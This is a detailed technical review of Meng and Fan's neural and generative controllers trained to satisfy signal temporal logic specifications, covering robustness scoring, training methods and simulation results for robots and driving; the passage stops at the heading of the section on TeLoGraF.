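# Chuchu Fan and Yue Meng's neural controllers for signal temporal logic tasks

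## Signal temporal logic and how a path is scored against it

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for timed requirements on quantities that change continuously, such as the position of a robot or the speed of a car. A typical requirement is "reach region A within 10 seconds and always stay out of region B". STL dates from 2004 and was first used in programs that checked whether a simulated signal met a requirement. Roboticists have since used STL formulas to search for commands that make a robot's path meet a requirement.

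Chuchu Fan, an associate professor at MIT, leads the REALM group. According to her department, MIT AeroAstro, the group uses formal methods, machine learning and control theory to design and verify safe autonomous systems. Yue Meng, a doctoral student in the group, works on machine learning for robot control. Meng and Fan have written a series of papers in which they train neural networks to satisfy signal temporal logic (STL) formulas.

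Meng and Fan (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control*, define the problem using a dynamics model, an STL formula φ called the specification, and a set of allowed starting states. The dynamics model consists of equations that predict the robot's next state from its current state and the command it receives. The task is to find a controller, a function that turns the current state into commands, such that the path from every allowed starting state satisfies φ. This is much harder than planning, which requires only one good path from one start, because there are usually infinitely many allowed starting states.

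### The language

The smallest piece of an STL formula is a predicate, a condition of the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where the function μ turns the state x into a single number. For "x is at least 2.5" the function is x − 2.5, and for "x is at most 3" it is 3 − x. Logical and temporal operators combine predicates into larger formulas. The table gives each operator's meaning at time t and the rule for its robustness score ρ, which measures how well a path satisfies the formula. A window [a,b] covers the moments from t + a to t + b.

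| Part | Symbol | True at time t when | Robustness score at time t |
|---|---|---|---|
| predicate | μ(x) ≥ 0 | μ is at least 0 in the current state | μ(x) in the current state |
| not | ¬φ | φ is false | −ρ(φ) |
| and | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | both are true | the smaller of ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂) |
| or | φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | at least one is true | the larger of ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂) |
| eventually | ◇[a,b] φ | φ is true at some moment in the window | the maximum of ρ(φ) over the window |
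| always | □[a,b] φ | φ is true at every moment in the window | the minimum of ρ(φ) over the window |
| until | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | φ₂ is true at some moment t′ in the window, and φ₁ is true from t to t′ | the maximum, over all t′ in the window, of min{ρ(φ₂) at t′, the minimum of ρ(φ₁) from t to t′} |

"Not", "and" and "until" suffice to define the rest. "Always φ", for instance, is shorthand for "it is not the case that eventually not φ", and the score rule follows from that: flipping the sign, taking the maximum and flipping the sign again gives the minimum. (Meng and Fan's 2023 paper prints the "until" rule without the "min" in front of the braces, which is a slip. Their later papers have it.)

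Operators can be nested. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2019) gives the example ◇[0,5] □[0,10] (x > 0), which means that x must become positive within 5 time units and then stay positive for 10 more. Checking it requires 15 time units of signal, the sum of the two windows. The "until" operator, U, expresses order. In a puzzle where a robot must collect a key before it passes a door, the formula is ¬door U key.

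### The robustness score

Take a robot on a line that must reach x ≥ 2.5 at some point in its first three steps and must keep x ≤ 3 the whole time:

φ = ◇[0,3] (x ≥ 2.5) ∧ □[0,3] (x ≤ 3)

Suppose the robot's positions are 0, 1, 2 and 2.8. For the "eventually" part, x − 2.5 takes the values −2.5, −1.5, −0.5 and 0.3, and the maximum is 0.3. For the "always" part, 3 − x takes the values 3, 2, 1 and 0.2, and the minimum is 0.2. "And" takes the smaller of the two, so the path scores 0.2. If the robot stops at 2.4 instead, the "eventually" part drops to −0.1, the "always" part rises to 0.6, and the path scores −0.1.

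A path satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. A score of exactly 0 is inconclusive, as Pant, Abbas and Mangharam note in *Smooth Operator*. They work with metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, and define each predicate's value as the distance to the edge of its region. The size of the score is then a literal safety margin. The line robot's first path scores 0.2, so any or all of its positions could shift by less than 0.2 in either direction and the path would still satisfy φ.

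That reading depends on the choice of μ. Meng and Fan, for example, use the product −(x − x_min)(x − x_max) to check whether a coordinate lies between two limits. The product has the right sign, but its size is in squared metres, so a formula that takes the "min" of it and a plain distance compares unlike quantities. For such formulas, the sign of the score shows whether the path satisfies the formula, but the size is at best a rough guide.

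The score also depends only on the most critical moment. If the line robot had waited at 0 for two more steps and then jumped to 2.8, the score would still be 0.2. Haghighi and colleagues consider this a defect for control. They compare two signals that must enter a band within ten steps. Both score 1, though one arrives sooner and stays longer. Their alternative adds up the margin over all the moments when the condition holds, and gives 2.5 to one signal and 7.5 to the other. Fan and Meng kept the standard score.

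Another limit is that the score describes only one run, as Dawson and Fan (2022) explain in *Robust Counterexample-guided Optimization for Planning from Differentiable Temporal Logic*. It gives little information about whether the same plan would work on another run, with wind or a slightly different start.

### A score with useful gradients

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters in whatever direction most improves some number. The robustness score is awkward for this purpose, because maxima and minima have kinks where no gradient exists, and because away from the kinks the gradient reaches only one moment of the path. Pant and colleagues therefore replaced the maximum of n numbers with a smooth version:

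smooth max(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/k) log(exp(k x₁) + … + exp(k xₙ))

The smooth minimum is the same formula with the signs flipped before and after. The constant k sets how closely the formula follows the true maximum, and the error bound takes one line to derive. If M is the largest of the numbers, the sum of exponentials is at least exp(kM) and at most n·exp(kM). Taking logarithms and dividing by k gives

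M ≤ smooth max ≤ M + log(n)/k

The error is largest when all n numbers are equal. The smooth minimum errs by at most the same amount, but downwards.

For small k the error can give the score the wrong sign. In the version of the example where the robot stops at 2.4, the "eventually" part has the values −2.5, −1.5, −0.5 and −0.1, so its true score is −0.1. With k = 1 the four exponentials add up to about 1.82, and the logarithm of that is about +0.60, a positive score even though the robot never reached its goal. The "always" part has the opposite error, with a smooth score of about −0.10 when the true score is 0.6. With k = 500, the value that Meng and Fan use in training, the error for four numbers is at most log(4)/500, which is below 0.003. This bound grows slowly with the length of the path and is about 0.009 for a hundred moments. Errors add up when operators are nested, so the score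 of the whole formula φ, with its "and" on top, can be off by about 0.004 over four moments.

One advantage of a small k is that it spreads the gradient over more positions. With k = 1 in the same example, about half of the gradient of the "eventually" part falls on the last position and a third on the position before it. With k = 500, practically all of it falls on the last. This drawback of a large k is limited, because the robot's last position depends on every earlier command, and the gradient flows back through the dynamics model to all of them.

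Even at k = 500, a path that misses its goal by a thousandth could get a positive smooth score. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) offers a smooth approximation that is positive only when the path satisfies the formula. With the log-sum-exp version, the safe course is to train on the smooth score and then judge the finished path by the exact score, which takes little computation.

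### Why the earlier planners were slow

Before Meng's work on learned controllers, Fan's group had built planners that search for a path once the task is known. In *Multi-agent Motion Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2022) represent a path as a short list of time-stamped waypoints joined by straight lines. They assume every robot already has a tracking controller that keeps it within a known distance of its reference path, and shrink the goals and enlarge the obstacles by that distance. The formula then becomes a set of linear inequalities over the waypoints, plus many yes-or-no choices.

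The choices come from "or" and "eventually". If the line robot planned with one waypoint per step, "eventually x ≥ 2.5" would add four binary variables, one for each moment the robot might arrive, at least one of which must equal 1. The inequality x ≥ 2.5 applies only at moments whose variable is 1. Problems of this form are called mixed-integer linear programs, and in the worst case the time to solve them grows exponentially with the number of binary variables. In the encoding of Sun and colleagues, that number grows with the number of operators in the formula times the square of the number of path segments.

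Any solution is guaranteed to yield a path that satisfies the formula, provided that the tracking controller performs as assumed. On eight benchmark tasks, run times ranged from 0.175 seconds, for one robot that had to reach a region and avoid two others, to 180.5 seconds, for a rover that had to visit four sites while returning regularly to charge and to transmit data. But the solver finds a path for specific starting positions, so a robot that starts somewhere else needs a new solution.

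Dawson and Fan dropped the binary variables and ran gradient search on the smooth score. They tested this on a satellite rendezvous, in which a chaser satellite had to come within 0.1 metres of its target but stay at least 2 metres away until it had slowed to 0.1 metres per second. A harder mission added ten seconds of loitering at a distance of 2 to 3 metres. The algorithm alternates between improving the plan and searching a fixed range of starting states for the one where the plan performs worst. It adds each such counterexample to the cases the next plan must handle. On average it took 53.7 seconds for the simpler mission and 194.2 seconds for the harder one. The plans failed against the worst case in 3 and 4 of 50 trials respectively. A mixed-integer solver could not solve either mission to optimality within an hour.

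Each of these plans includes feedback gains and covers a bounded box of starting positions and velocities, so one plan works for many starts. A start outside the box or a change in the mission still requires about one to three more minutes of computing. Gradient search can also get stuck at a plan that no small change improves, and it isn't guaranteed to find a valid plan where one exists. A fast method with that guarantee is unlikely to be found, because finding a path that satisfies an STL formula is NP-hard, as Meng and Fan (2025) point out in *TeLoGraF*. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

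Learning does the computationally heavy search once, during training, over many sampled starts. Handling a new start then takes little more computation than running the network. Fan and Meng have done this in two ways. In neural predictive control and the later TGPO, they train the network directly on the formula. In their diffusion policy for driving and in TeLoGraF, they train a generative network on example paths, each of which already satisfies its formula.

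### Diffusion models and flow matching

A diffusion model generates data by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise to example paths in many small steps, and a neural network learns to predict the noise at each step. To make a new path, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts the noise the network predicts.

Flow matching trains the network to predict a velocity instead. In TeLoGraF's version, each training step picks a noise sample z and an example path p, takes a random point t·p + (1 − t)·z on the straight line between them, and teaches the network to output the velocity p − z. To generate a new path, the model starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1, often in fewer steps than diffusion needs.

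For the line robot, either method would start with four random numbers and turn them into four positions. In this basic form, neither method computes a robustness score, so whether the robot gets past 2.5 and stays below 3 depends on the example paths and how well the network has learned from them.

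## Controllers trained directly on the formula, tested in simulation

### Neural predictive control (2023)

In neural predictive control, Meng and Fan train a network without example paths. The method needs a dynamics model that gradients can pass through.

1. The program draws a batch of starting states at random from the allowed set.
2. The network reads each state and outputs a whole sequence of commands, one for each of the next T time steps. T lies between 10 and 25 and a step lasts 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, so the planning horizon is one to five seconds.
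3. The dynamics model turns each command sequence into a predicted path.
4. The program computes the smooth robustness score of each path.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce the average of max(0, γ − score) over the batch, with γ = 0.5.

The cap at γ means that a path scoring 0.5 or more contributes nothing to the loss, so only the starts that fail or barely pass affect training. Suppose two starts score 0.2 and −0.1, and a change to the network would move them to 1.2 and −0.5. The average score would rise from 0.05 to 0.35, so training on the plain average would favour the change even though the failing path gets worse. The capped loss would rise from 0.45 to 0.5, so training on that loss would not favour it. If the loss reaches zero, every sampled start satisfies the formula with a margin of about 0.5, though starts that the program never sampled could still fail.

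Where speed or directness also matters, Meng and Fan add a second term to the loss, usually the average distance to the goal.

### Jumps, timers and the stop sign

The state given to the network includes the robot's surroundings. In the driving task, it contains the car's speed, its position relative to the next intersection, the gap to the car ahead, that car's speed, and a timer. Two indicators show whether the intersection has a stop sign or a light and whether the car must yield. When the car moves on to a new intersection, several of these values jump, and no gradient exists at the jump. Meng and Fan replace the hard switch with a blend that gives ordinary motion the weight (1 + tanh(w·I))/2 and the jump the remaining weight, where I is positive during ordinary motion and negative when a jump is due. At w·I = 2, ordinary motion has a weight of 0.98. Close to the switch, however, the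 model predicts a mixture of the old and new values that never occurs on the road.

Meng and Fan add a timer τ to the state so that replanning doesn't shift a task's deadlines. The formula □[5,10] (stay at A) sets times relative to the present moment, so a controller that replans a second later with the same formula will aim to be at A from second 6 to second 11 of the task, and can keep postponing its arrival forever. With the timer, the rule becomes "at every moment within the horizon, if τ is between 5 and 10, be at A". At τ = 7, the network's input shows that three seconds of staying remain.

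The stop-sign rule uses a timer too. The car must wait at the sign for one second and then enter the intersection, unless it has to yield:

◇[0,T] (τ > 1) ∧ (yield → □[0,T] (x < 0))

Here x is the car's position, with 0 at the intersection, and the timer runs only while x is between −1 and 0. Suppose the car has no need to yield and crosses that stretch in 0.4 seconds. The timer peaks at 0.4, the "eventually" part scores −0.6, and the loss is 1.1. The gradient passes back through the timer and the dynamics model and pushes the commands toward braking. As written, the loss reaches zero only when the timer reaches 1.5, so training with the margin γ would make the car wait half a second longer than the rule requires.

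However, the formula does not include speed. A car could satisfy it by creeping along the stretch for more than a second without stopping, so a high score is weaker evidence of a full stop than it seems.

Meng and Fan also put obstacle sizes, positions and time limits into the state, so one trained network can handle a family of formulas that differ only in those numbers.

In use, the network predicts a full command sequence, the robot executes only the first command, and the network predicts again from the new state. This is model predictive control, except that the network replaces the solver that normally runs at every step. If the predicted path violates the specification, a backup policy takes over.

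### Results on six tasks

Meng and Fan published their results in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in November 2023. They compared the network with several kinds of rival:

- Three versions of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error from a reward and needs no equations of motion. The rewards here were a hand-written one, the robustness score, and a plain "satisfied or not".
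- MBPO and PETS, two reinforcement learning methods that first learn a dynamics model from data.
- Classical solvers: model predictive control with standard optimisation software, the mixed-integer planner of Sun and colleagues, and a gradient planner similar to Dawson and Fan's.
- The cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many candidates, keeps the ones with the highest robustness scores and samples again around those.

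The table shows how the network did without its backup policy.

| Task | What the formula requires | Against the best rival other than CEM | Against CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| driving | keep clear of the car ahead, obey stop signs and red lights | at most about 3% lower | much higher |
| maze | reach goals and avoid obstacles | at most about 3% lower | much higher |
| ship avoidance | stay in the river and avoid obstacles | at most about 3% lower | slightly lower |
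| ship tracking | as above, and return to the centreline before a time allowance runs out | 20% higher | slightly lower |
| navigation | reach targets, avoid obstacles, recharge in time and stay at the charger for a set period | 45% higher | slightly lower |
| manipulation | move a seven-joint arm to its goals within its joint limits, avoiding an obstacle | 8% higher | much higher |

Meng and Fan calculate these percentages over short segments of a run, starting a segment at every time step and counting the share that satisfy the formula. This is more lenient than counting whole runs. In the ship tasks, a run lasts 200 steps, and one momentary violation falls inside at most 11 segments if the horizon is 10 steps, or 26 if it is 25. A run with one such violation can therefore still score 94.5% with the shorter horizon and 87% with the longer one.

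Part of the gain over reinforcement learning comes from training on the exact equations of motion, which soft actor-critic does not use and MBPO and PETS have to estimate. Meng and Fan suggest that the gain comes from using the dynamics and the gradient of the formula. CEM, which uses no gradients, did slightly better than their controller on ship tracking and navigation, where the controller's lead over the other rivals was largest. Meng and Fan attribute this to short horizons and few command dimensions, which make sampling easy. With the backup policy switched on, their controller beat CEM throughout.

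Speed is the clearer advantage. The network alone ran 10 to 100 times faster than the classical solvers and about as fast as the reinforcement learning policies. Even with the backup policy, it was three times faster than CEM. Training took 2 to 12 hours on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2017.

Meng and Fan also varied the training settings on the driving task. The table shows the share of segments that satisfied the formula from starting states held back from training.

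| Setting | Results |
|---|---|
| cap γ | 0: 78.8%; 0.1: 91.2%; 0.5: 95.7%; 1.0: 95.5% |
| sharpness k of the smooth score | 1: 54.2%; 10: 94.6%; 100: 95.7%; 10,000: 95.6% |
| number of sampled starts | 200: 66.3%; 800: 83.6%; 6,400: 92.0%; 50,000: 95.7% |

With γ = 0, the loss reaches zero as soon as a path barely passes, and a controller that barely passes from a training start easily fails from a slightly different one. The poor result at k = 1 is consistent with the fact that the smooth score can have the wrong sign when k is small. The choice of k hardly matters from 10 upwards, so there is little concern on this task that a large k concentrates the gradient on too few moments. Network size also made almost no difference.

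The number of sampled starts mattered more. With 200 starts, the network satisfied the formula on 80.0% of segments in training but only 66.3% on new starts. With 50,000, this gap disappeared. Training on 800 starts was enough to slightly outperform the mixed-integer planner, the best classical method on this task at 83%.

### TGPO (2025)

Neural predictive control needs a model with usable gradients. That is a serious restriction for walking robots, whose motion changes abruptly when their feet strike the ground. In the October 2025 preprint *TGPO* (Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization), Meng, Chen and Fan drop this requirement and use reinforcement learning instead.

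Reinforcement learning has two difficulties with STL. First, the right action depends on history, since a robot that must visit A and then B has to keep track of whether it has already visited A. Second, the robustness score is available only at the end of the path, so a long failed attempt gives little indication of which action was wrong. Meng and colleagues attribute the second difficulty to the times that a formula leaves unspecified. For example, "Eventually reach A and eventually reach B, both within 160 steps" does not specify when to reach each region or which comes first. Once the times are chosen, such as step 35 for A and step 120 for B, the task becomes two ordinary goal-reaching problems in a row.

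TGPO therefore begins by rewriting the formula as a list of things to reach at a given time and things to maintain over a given window. "Eventually" becomes a reach with an open time, and "always" becomes something to maintain. The key-and-door rule, ¬door U[0,100] key, becomes "reach the key at time τ" and "avoid the door from 0 to τ", with τ anywhere from 0 to 100. Nested formulas unfold from the outside in. One of the test formulas contains

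◇[40,80] (A₂ ∧ ◇[10,20] □[0,10] A₃)

which has two open times. The robot reaches A₂ at τ₁, between steps 40 and 80, and begins a ten-step stay in A₃ another τ₂ steps later, with τ₂ between 10 and 20. If τ₁ = 50 and τ₂ = 15, it must be in A₃ from step 65 to step 75. The method as tested leaves out formulas with "or" and rules of the form "always eventually".

With the times fixed, a few extra numbers are enough to record the history. The state gains a clock, a counter for the current subgoal, a flag for a stay in progress and one flag per constraint to show whether the robot has broken it. The reward then has something to measure at every step:

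- a term that grows as the robot gets closer to the current subgoal
- a bonus of 20 for each subgoal completed
- another 20 for completing all of them with no constraint broken
- a penalty for broken constraints
- the robustness score, added at the final step

The network trains on this reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

Choosing good times is a separate search problem, because many schedules are physically impossible. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward will follow from a given state. TGPO's critic also takes the schedule as input, so it can rate a schedule before the robot moves. The search starts from a random schedule, shifts one of the times by a single step and uses the critic to rate the result. It always accepts a better-rated schedule, and accepts a worse one with probability exp(new rating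 − old rating), which falls quickly as the new rating drops. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample a large space while favoring its more promising parts. Training mixes these schedules with purely random ones and with the best found so far.

The mixture matters because an untrained critic is a poor guide for choosing schedules. On the simplest robot, the success rate was 80.33% with random schedules alone, 53.79% with critic-guided schedules alone, and 88.99% with the full mixture. Results varied by about 9 points between training runs, so the mixture's advantage over random schedules is less certain than the harm from using critic-guided schedules alone.

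### TGPO's results

Meng and colleagues tested five simulated robots on ten formulas each: a point moving in a plane, a wheeled robot, a seven-joint arm, a quadrotor and a four-legged "ant". Paths lasted 100 steps, or 200 for the ant. That is 10 to 20 seconds for the point, the quadrotor and the ant, well beyond the horizon of the 2023 controller. A path counted as a success only if the whole path satisfied the formula, so the success rates are not comparable with the 2023 figures, which were shares of segments.

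TGPO succeeded on 87.53% of paths for the point robot, 86.46% for the quadrotor and 61.57% for the ant. The best competing method on the point robot, a reinforcement learning method that stores the entire past path in the state, reached 84.11%, but its success rate fell sharply on the other robots. Most competing methods stayed below 10% on the quadrotor and the ant. The test procedure favoured the other methods, because each got ten attempts per starting state and kept the path with the highest robustness score, while TGPO picked one schedule by the critic's rating and ran it once.

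For the ant experiments, Meng and colleagues first trained a separate policy that walks the ant to any chosen point, then used it with every method. So the 61.57% measures how well TGPO places waypoints for an ant that can already walk.

To find out which rewards mattered, they removed parts of the reward on the point robot.

| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| final robustness score only | 11.73% |
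| plus penalty for broken constraints | 46.85% |
| plus penalty and subgoal bonus | 49.80% |
| plus penalty and distance to the current subgoal | 84.59% |
| full reward | 88.99% |

The distance term and the penalty account for most of the rise. The distance term is possible only because TGPO has fixed the times; without a schedule, there is no "current subgoal" to approach. Memory matters as much. Success fell from 84.59% to 47.51% when Meng and colleagues kept the penalty and distance terms but removed the progress flags from the state, and to 11.43% when they also removed the clock.

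A schedule also fixes the order of visits, so TGPO can produce different routes for the same formula. In one task, the ant had to visit two regions within 160 steps and avoid an obstacle in the middle of the scene for 200 steps. The critic gave low ratings to schedules that required the first visit within about 40 steps or put the two visits too close together. The good schedules fell into two groups, one for each order of visits. A schedule from each group sent the ant along a different route, and both routes satisfied the formula. This is a single example, and Meng and colleagues did not measure diversity across tasks.

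### Gradients or trial and error

The TGPO experiments compare against a version of the 2023 method. It did well on the arm, succeeded much less often on the quadrotor and failed completely on the ant. Meng and colleagues think it probably failed on the ant because the simulator's approximate gradients do not match the real effect of a command. Path length does not seem to be the problem, since on the point robot the gradient method kept its success rate as the horizon grew to 1,000 steps, while the rival reinforcement learning methods declined steeply.

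Unlike the 2023 controller, the version they tested outputs one command at a time, trains on the full path, and has no backup policy. The comparison therefore shows the limits of training by gradients through a simulator more than it shows how the complete 2023 system would have performed.

Later work suggests that gradients can be used even for tasks that involve contact. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) also differentiate the smooth robustness score through a simulator, which models contacts as slightly soft. They train a population of policies at once. Policies that behave alike share their gradients, and a repulsion term pushes them apart so that they do not all settle on the same poor solution. The method was tested on six drone and robot-arm tasks, including hitting a ping-pong ball to a target, and had the highest average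 success on five. Policies for two tasks worked on real robots without further training, whereas Meng and Fan's 2023 controller and TGPO have results only in simulation. Zheng and colleagues criticise the 2023 controller for relying on path prediction and a backup mechanism while the robot is running.

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, also use reinforcement learning, but handle rules that TGPO leaves out. They translate the formula into an automaton, a set of states with clocks that records which obligations are still open, and reward the robot for keeping the automaton in accepting states. One of their test rules, an "always eventually" rule with an "or" inside it, requires the robot to return to the centre within 30 steps whenever it visits either of two outer regions. Their method satisfied the full specification at or near the maximum rate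 in five simulated environments. Its memory holds a fixed number of open obligations, 50 in the tests, and can run out on formulas that create many at once.

Neither 2026 paper includes TGPO among its rivals, so how it compares with these newer methods is still an open question.

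## Generative policies trained on example paths, tested for rule-keeping and diversity

### A driving policy that must vary

Neural predictive control outputs one command sequence for each state, but a traffic simulator needs more than one because real drivers in the same situation act differently. In *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic*, Meng and Fan (2025) train a diffusion model to generate many different paths under the same specification. The work first appeared in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in October 2024.

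Recordings of traffic do not supply this variety, because each recorded scene has only one outcome. NuScenes, the dataset that Meng and Fan use, contains 5.5 hours of driving in Boston and Singapore. Networks that imitate recordings also tend to reproduce the most common behaviour. Yuan and Kitani (2019) showed this in *Diverse Trajectory Forecasting with Determinantal Point Processes*, using an artificial crossroads where 80% of cars went straight on and 10% turned each way. They drew ten samples from a standard generative network, and these were about ten times closer to their nearest neighbours than samples from a network trained to spread its samples out.

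### From one recorded path to 192 examples

Meng and Fan start from an STL template with seven parameters. One is the driving mode: keep the lane, change left or change right. The others are a minimum and a maximum speed, a minimum gap to other vehicles, a minimum and a maximum distance from the lane's centreline, and a maximum angle to the lane. For lane keeping, the formula is

□[0,T] (v_min ≤ speed ≤ v_max) ∧ □[0,T] (gap ≥ d_safe) ∧ □[0,T] (d_min ≤ distance to lane ≤ d_max) ∧ □[0,T] (|angle to lane| ≤ θ_max)

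For a lane change, the last two parts refer to the neighbouring lane and begin with ◇[0,T] □[0,T], "eventually always", which gives the car time to change lanes. Since the paths end at T, the inner "always" presumably ends there too. If so, a car satisfies this part of the rule if it is properly in the new lane at the last step.

A student spent four days labelling the driving mode of every recorded path. The other six parameters come from the path itself. For example, v_max is the driver's top speed, and d_safe is the smallest gap the driver left. The recorded path therefore scores exactly 0, which Meng and Fan count here as satisfied. The rules describe how one person drove through one scene, not traffic law. They allow speeding if the driver was speeding, and the permitted speed range is very narrow if the driver held a steady speed.

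With the formula fixed, an optimiser produces the missing outcomes. For each scene and each of the three modes, it starts from 64 random command sequences and improves each one by gradient descent until the robustness score reaches 0. The commands are a turn rate and an acceleration for each of 20 half-second steps, and a simple car model turns them into a ten-second path. This produces 192 paths for each recorded outcome, and took five hours for the whole dataset.

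On scenes held back from training, 74.6% of the optimiser's paths satisfied their formula. Meng and Fan describe no step that removes the other paths, so some of the examples that the diffusion model learns from probably violate their formula.

### RefineNet

The diffusion model receives the seven parameters and a summary of the scene, which covers the car's own state, its lane and the two next to it, and up to eight vehicles within 50 metres. It turns random noise into a command sequence in 100 denoising steps.

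Training a plain diffusion model on the optimiser's good example paths was not enough to make it keep the rules. Its compliance rate was 5.0%, compared with 7.8% for one trained on the original recordings. However, its paths that satisfied the formula covered about twice as much area.

Meng and Fan therefore add a second network, RefineNet, which takes the candidate with the highest robustness score from the last five denoising steps. It adds a correction to that path's commands only if the path violates the formula. Meng and Fan train RefineNet after the diffusion model, whose parameters they then hold fixed, and compare two training losses. One is max(0, 0.5 − score), which they also used for neural predictive control, and the other rewards diversity.

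### How the diversity measure works

The diversity measure compares every pair of generated paths. If both paths in a pair are valid, their similarity is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them. Identical paths have a similarity of 1, and paths far apart have a similarity near 0. If either path violates the formula, the similarity is set to 0. These numbers fill a table K with one row and one column per path, and the measure is

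tr(I − (K + I)⁻¹)

where I is the identity matrix and tr adds up the diagonal. An equivalent form is the sum of λ/(λ + 1) over the eigenvalues λ of K, which makes small cases easy to check.

| Two paths | Eigenvalues of K | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| both violate the formula | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| one is valid | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
| both are valid but identical | 2 and 0 | 0.67 |
| both are valid and far apart | 1 and 1 | 1 |

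Meng and Fan take their diversity measure from Yuan and Kitani, who interpret it as the expected size of a random selection from the set of paths, under a rule that rarely picks two similar paths together. Yuan and Kitani prefer it to the probability of selecting the whole set, which is zero when any two paths are identical. In their tests with 50 samples, training on the logarithm of that probability failed.

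The measure increases with both validity and variety, but not equally. A set of 64 identical valid paths scores 64/65, or about 0.98, while a set with two valid paths far apart and 62 violations scores 1. A network trained on this measure alone can therefore raise its score more by adding one new way of driving than by repairing dozens of bad paths.

Meng and Fan print the measure as a loss to be minimised, which must be a mistake, because a network would reach the minimum of 0 by violating the formula on every path. Yuan and Kitani put a minus sign in front of the measure. The printed loss also gives gradient descent no way to repair a violating path, since such a path has only zeros in K and small changes to the path leave them at zero. RefineNet did learn to repair paths, so the actual training code presumably softens the cut-off or adds another term.

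### Results on recorded scenes

Meng and Fan can guide the trained policy while it is in use by moving the sample along the gradient of the robustness score during the last five denoising steps. Zhong and colleagues introduced this kind of guidance for traffic simulation in 2023 with a method called CTG, which is much slower because it applies the guidance at every denoising step. The comparison also includes TrafficSim, an older type of generative network with a penalty for broken rules.

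In the table, "scenes solved" is the share of scenes with at least one valid path. Entropy measures how widely the turn rates and accelerations of the valid paths vary.

| Method | Scenes solved | Compliance rate | Entropy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| optimiser | 96.1% | 74.6% | 2.12 | 36.2 |
| TrafficSim | 69.9% | 33.5% | 1.06 | 0.04 |
| CTG | 83.3% | 26.7% | 1.38 | 13.6 |
| diffusion model without RefineNet | 62.4% | 7.8% | 0.78 | 0.17 |
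| RefineNet trained for rule-keeping | 81.7% | 57.3% | 1.15 | 0.17 |
| RefineNet trained for diversity | 78.2% | 44.2% | 1.41 | 0.17 |
| the same, with guidance | 84.0% | 54.4% | 1.74 | 0.79 |

With guidance, the policy had twice CTG's compliance rate and ran 17 times faster. It was 46 times faster than the optimiser and reached about four fifths of the optimiser's entropy. But nearly half of its paths violated the formula, and in 16% of scenes it produced no valid path.

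Most of the rule-keeping comes from RefineNet. Without guidance, the compliance rate is 7.8% without RefineNet and 57.3% or 44.2% with it, depending on the loss. The policy therefore relies less on pure imitation than its name suggests. The diffusion model supplies varied starting points, and RefineNet, which is trained on the formula itself, repairs them.

Training RefineNet for diversity instead of rule-keeping raised entropy by 22% and lowered compliance by 13 percentage points. In their text, Meng and Fan give the drop in compliance as 3%, a figure that fits the share of scenes solved, which fell from 81.7% to 78.2%. Guidance recovered most of the lost compliance. Meng and Fan report no test of guidance with the rule-keeping version, which had the highest compliance rate of any learned method.

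Meng and Fan compute entropy from valid paths only, which complicates comparisons of diversity between methods. A method that produces more valid paths has more paths that can differ from each other, so part of the entropy lead over CTG may reflect the higher compliance rate. The comparison between the two RefineNets does not have this problem, because entropy rose while compliance fell.

The test scenes may also be easier than new ones. Meng and Fan took 16,805 moments at close intervals from 850 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each, and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to testing. The training set contains almost exactly 70% of the moments, which suggests that they split by moment rather than by drive. If so, a test moment could come just after a training moment from the same drive.

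### Results at the wheel

Meng and Fan also tested the policy in a driving simulation, on 26 difficult stretches from NuScenes with parked cars to avoid or curved lanes to follow. At each step the policy generated 64 paths, and the simulated car carried out only the first command of the path with the highest robustness score. For these runs they set the parameters to the widest limits found in the training data, so the compliance rates can't be compared with the earlier ones.

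| Method | Compliance rate | Runs ending in a collision | Runs ending out of lane | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain diffusion model | 16.8% | 3 of 26 | 0 | 0.03 |
| CTG | 70.4% | 3 of 26 | 0 | 9.28 |
| RefineNet without guidance | 44.8% | 5 of 26 | 4 of 26 | 0.06 |
| RefineNet with guidance | 76.3% | 2 of 26 | 0 | 0.38 |

Meng and Fan report collision rates of 0.077 for their guided policy and 0.115 for CTG, and describe theirs as the lowest. The difference is one crash, far too small to rank the two methods on safety. The difference in speed is reliable. A simulation step lasts half a second, and of the two, only the guided policy runs fast enough to keep up with real time.

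The plain diffusion model crashed no more often than CTG, even though five in six of its paths violated the formula. The car follows only the best of 64 paths, so one good path is enough. RefineNet without guidance had more failures than the plain model despite a much higher compliance rate, although with 26 runs that could be chance. A high compliance rate is therefore weak evidence that a car will drive safely when the software can pick the best path. The compliance rate matters more for a simulator that populates a road with randomly drawn paths.

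Adjusting the parameters also controls the policy's behaviour. In one scene, a car was waiting to enter a busy roundabout. With a speed limit of 1 metre per second, it waited until every other car had gone. At 4 metres per second, it joined the queue but gave way to fast vehicles, and at 6 it joined and held its place.

Meng and Fan repeated the experiment with people walking past a robot, using 1,000 recorded encounters. The guided policy complied on 92.1% of paths, compared with 66.5% for CTG. TrafficSim complied on 96.6%, but its valid paths covered only about a third as much area as the guided policy's, the same trade-off as in the driving experiment. Every method complied more often than it had in driving, perhaps because the rule, to reach a goal without hitting the robot, is simpler.

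RefineNet changes only paths that violate the formula, so it cannot add diversity when the diffusion model produces valid paths that are all alike. Meng and Fan say this rarely happens.

### TeLoGraF: one model for many formulas

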